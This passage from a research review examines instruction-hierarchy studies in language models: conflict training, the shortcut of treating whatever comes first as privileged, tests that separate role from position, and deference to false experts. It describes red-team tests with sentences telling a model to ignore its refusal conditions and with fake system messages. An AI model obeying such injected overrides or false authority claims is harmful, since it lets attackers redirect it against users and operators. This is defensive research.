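A general sense of rank should have raised all three scores. In the two that rose, the lower party is the user, and in the test with hidden instructions it is a tool. The model may therefore have become warier of users and tools without learning a ranking that also covers developers. (If the training conflicts rarely set a developer against the system message, even a model with a general ranking might have had trouble connecting that pair to it.)

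Guo and colleagues also found that refusal can be mistaken for obedience. When they left out the tasks that penalise needless refusals, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) uses the training examples furthest from ordinary use. In each of its 9,544 examples, the system message and the user message each ask the model to process the other. For example, the system message might ask the model to wrap the user's message in XML tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct reply wraps the user's request in tags without carrying it out.

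Training raised performance under conflict, measured as a share of performance without conflict, by 34.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 in Gemma4-12B. All ten categories improved, including safety rules, tool outputs and conflicts in other languages. Performance on tasks without conflict changed little on average (+1.7 and −1.1 points).

Adding these examples to 6,306 more conventional conflicts raised scores by a further 18.0 and 10.5 points over training on the conventional ones alone. If the model has a shared core concept of authority, variety should help in this way. But the combined set was also two and a half times as large, and Chen's team did not train on an equally large set of conventional conflicts. They also say the model learns to treat higher-ranked instructions as functions and lower-ranked ones as data. That is cruder than the rule above, under which a user's compatible instructions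 still count as instructions.

All three studies are hard to reconcile with completely separate representations for formatting and safety conflicts, unless the training taught a general habit or a rule in words. They don't show whether models have one representation of authority or several with a shared core. That would require knowing what fraction of the gain carried over, and the benchmarks differ too much in difficulty and scoring to estimate it. The studies also tested only conflicts over role rank, so they don't show whether models represent the authority of experts in the same way.

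### Shortcuts that look like rank

A model can generalise to new attacks without learning to tell roles apart. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built according to Wallace's framework. Each test prompt told the model under what conditions to refuse, then made a request that met those conditions. They then added a sentence telling the model to ignore the conditions, either in the user's message or in the system message, where it would carry much more authority.

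The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2% when it came from the system message. The original model was more sensitive to role, refusing 100% of the time for the user and 74% for the system message. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to react to the sentence, whoever wrote it. In a test that put the sentence only in user messages, the model would have appeared to obey the hierarchy almost perfectly.

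The team then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising attacks. In each example, the system message set a task and the user message could be read as either data or a new instruction. The training raised resistance to one set of hijacking attempts from 4% to 33%. But when the team swapped the contents of the two messages, the model's output hardly changed. It had learned to carry out certain kinds of task, such as grammar checking, largely regardless of which message they appeared in. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance further, to 72%.

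A second shortcut remained, in which the model treated whatever came first in the prompt as privileged. In one test, adding a general sentence before the system message's real task cut success from 100% to below 50%. Shifting only the numbers that encode each token's position had a similar effect. A probe for role rank in such a model might instead detect distance from the start of the prompt, and it would transfer perfectly between formatting and safety conflicts as long as both used the same layout.

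### Position, role and label

An instruction's position, role and label normally change together, but Laddha and colleagues varied them separately while keeping the instruction's text fixed. They tested 14 open-weight models from three families, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models with and without written reasoning, which brought the total to 26 configurations, and scored 1,887,356 replies.

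Each of their 1,080 scenarios has a task and up to five instructions, and no reply can follow all of them. The tasks are choosing a tool, choosing where to write a file, formatting output, ordering three steps, and deciding whether to refuse an action. The instructions come from an operator policy, a repository's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. In one trial, each of the five specified a different style for field names, and Qwen3-8B used the one in the tool result. A program scored every reply, and the percentages below count only replies that followed exactly one source.

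| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two lines wins, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two lines wins, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator's line, sent first, beats a later line | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Effect of the real system role, tool and file tasks | −6 to −49 points | −9 to −30 | −11 to −14 |
| Effect of the real system role, formatting tasks | −4 to +3 | −4 to +13 | +11 to +14 |
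| Effect of the real system role, ordering and refusal | −29 to 0 | −27 to 0 | +19 to +26 |

The last three rows compare an operator's policy in the system message (or the developer message, for gpt-oss) with the same text, including its label, in a user message. Both versions come before the opposing instruction. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed the policy instead of the opposing instruction *less* often when the policy was in the system message, in all 26 configurations.

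One reason could be the layout of the prompt. All three chat formats put the descriptions of available tools in the system or developer turn. A one-line policy there sits next to a block of technical text, whereas the labelled version comes after that block. None of the 26 configurations showed a clear drop on formatting tasks, which need no tools. Laddha's team say their comparison can't separate the effect of the role from that of the tool descriptions.

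The tool descriptions can't fully explain the drop, because the ordering and refusal tasks also come with tools, and there the developer role helped gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points. Models may also learn to treat a user's message as something to act on and a system message as background, which would matter most when the reply is an action. Moving the tool descriptions to a separate message would show how much of the drop they cause.

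If a model had a general sense of rank and connected the system role to it, putting an instruction in that role should make the model more likely to follow it on any task. In Qwen, the system role mostly has the opposite effect. In gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to rank system over developer over user, it helps on some tasks and hurts on others. That looks more like several task-specific mechanisms than one, although gpt-oss could have a general preference for the developer that something stronger overrides when the model picks a tool. There is some evidence for such a preference: when the operator's instruction came last, the model followed it in 88% of conflicts if it was in the developer message and in 54–63% if it was in labelled user text.

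Qwen may have a concept of rank even though it disregards system messages. In another experiment, each instruction carried a priority number, and the system message included a rule that lower numbers win. Qwen3.5-27B with written reasoning followed this rule in 98.5% of decided replies, yet when an operator's instruction was sent first, the model sided with it only 35% of the time. Zheng and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3.6-35B. Its score on instruction conflicts rose from 71% to 91% when the prompt included the rule that the system message takes precedence. These models can apply an explicit ranking, but they seem to lack a reliable link from the chat role to that ranking. A probe fitted on role conflicts could easily miss a concept that the model uses only when the prompt mentions it.

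### Does each source have one strength?

A model with a single scale of authority might place every source somewhere on it and use those places in every conflict. *Luce's choice axiom* makes this precise. It says that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available. Each source *i* then has one strength *v*<sub>i</sub>, and its chance of winning against any set of rivals is

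*P*(*i* wins) = *v*<sub>i</sub> / (sum of the strengths of all the sources in conflict)

Suppose the operator has a strength of 6, the user 3 and a tool result 1. The model follows the operator in 6/9 ≈ 67% of conflicts between operator and user, and the user in 75% of conflicts between user and tool result. When all three conflict, it must follow the operator 60% of the time, the user 30% and the tool result 10%, so the results for pairs determine the results for every larger conflict.

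Without the axiom, they don't. Laddha and colleagues give an example in which a model's order of preference among three sources, A, B and C, varies from reply to reply.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of preference | A, B, C (50%); B, A, C (20%); C, B, A (30%) | A, B, C (20%); B, A, C (50%); C, A, B (30%) |
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C, and B beats C | 70% each | 70% each |
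| Winner when all three conflict | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A 20%, B 50%, C 30% |

The pairwise results look the same in both models. Luce's axiom applied to those results predicts 41%, 41% and 18% for the three-way conflict, which is wrong for both models. So pairwise tests can make a model that switches between several rankings look as if it has one scale.

The team fitted one strength per source to conflicts between two sources, then used those strengths to forecast conflicts among three and five. Because order matters so much, they started with a forecast based on position alone and checked whether adding the strengths improved it. It did in both gpt-oss models and in 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but in only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations. The largest gain was 0.139 nats per reply, meaning the forecast gave about 15% more probability to what the model did. In the gpt-oss models, the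 gain was only 3–6%.

For Qwen 3, a forecast that uses only the order of the instructions and the task's place among them recovers 60–76% of the possible improvement over guessing. For gpt-oss, position and source strengths together recover only about 12% in the smaller model and 43% in the larger one, so a single strength per source leaves much of the behaviour unexplained even in the family where it reliably improves the forecast. A strength also need not represent authority, because in most configurations models carried out a user's line more often than the same line from a tool even when nothing opposed it.

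In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) tested a related idea about social standing, that each sign of authority adds a fixed weight to one side. Six models had to give one sleeping bag to either of two injured people. Lee varied whether the two had job titles (surgeon and nurse) and whether the surgeon's injury came with a medical report, with 200 runs for each combination. If the weights add up, the report should matter equally with and without the titles. It didn't in two of the five models that Lee could analyse this way, and those two deviated in opposite directions. In a separate dispute between a student and a professor, a medical report led models to protect the student when the student held it, but a report held by the professor did not have the same effect.

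These results are evidence against models adding up a single number for authority, but not against a single representation of it. A model could represent the professor's standing accurately and still respond in ways meant to protect the weaker party. Forecasts based on Luce's axiom have the same limitation, because a model may use one authority signal differently depending on the task.

### Could obeying operators mean believing false experts?

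If authority over action and authority over belief share a representation, a developer who strengthens one may also strengthen the other. This risk is serious because models already defer a great deal. Laddha and colleagues cite Kumar and Chopra's finding that, in seven of eight models, 45–88% of correct answers were overturned by a note from a "verified source" supporting a wrong answer.

Those seven include gpt-oss-20b, which usually sides with the operator when it picks a side, and Qwen3.5-27B, which usually doesn't. Both are susceptible to false sources. This is weak evidence that deference to sources can vary independently of deference to operators, but two models from different companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much.

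With a shared core, a developer who steers could avoid most of the cost. Let *d*<sub>rank</sub> and *d*<sub>expert</sub> have length 1 and a cosine of 0.26. Steering along

*d*<sub>rank</sub> − 0.26 *d*<sub>expert</sub>

leaves the expert direction untouched, and at equal strength it keeps √(1 − 0.26²) ≈ 97% of the effect on role rank. If there is only one representation, the same subtraction leaves nothing to steer with. (This assumes, as before, that the model responds to each task's whole direction. If it reads only the core, the correction fails.)

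The effect of training could even go the other way. In hierarchy training, false claims to authority typically come from lower-ranked sources. One attack that Guo's team held back for testing was a fake system message that gives the attacker authority, and the trained model resisted it better. A model that learns to check whether a claim to authority comes from a source entitled to make it might also give less weight to a user who says that a physician thinks the answer is vitamin D. It might then give more weight than before to the same claim in the system message, so an operator's honest mistake about medicine would do more harm. If the model represents these kinds of authority separately, neither weight should change. Guo, Zheng and Chen tested refusals, jailbreaks and general ability, but not whether their models became more or less likely to believe a wrong expert.
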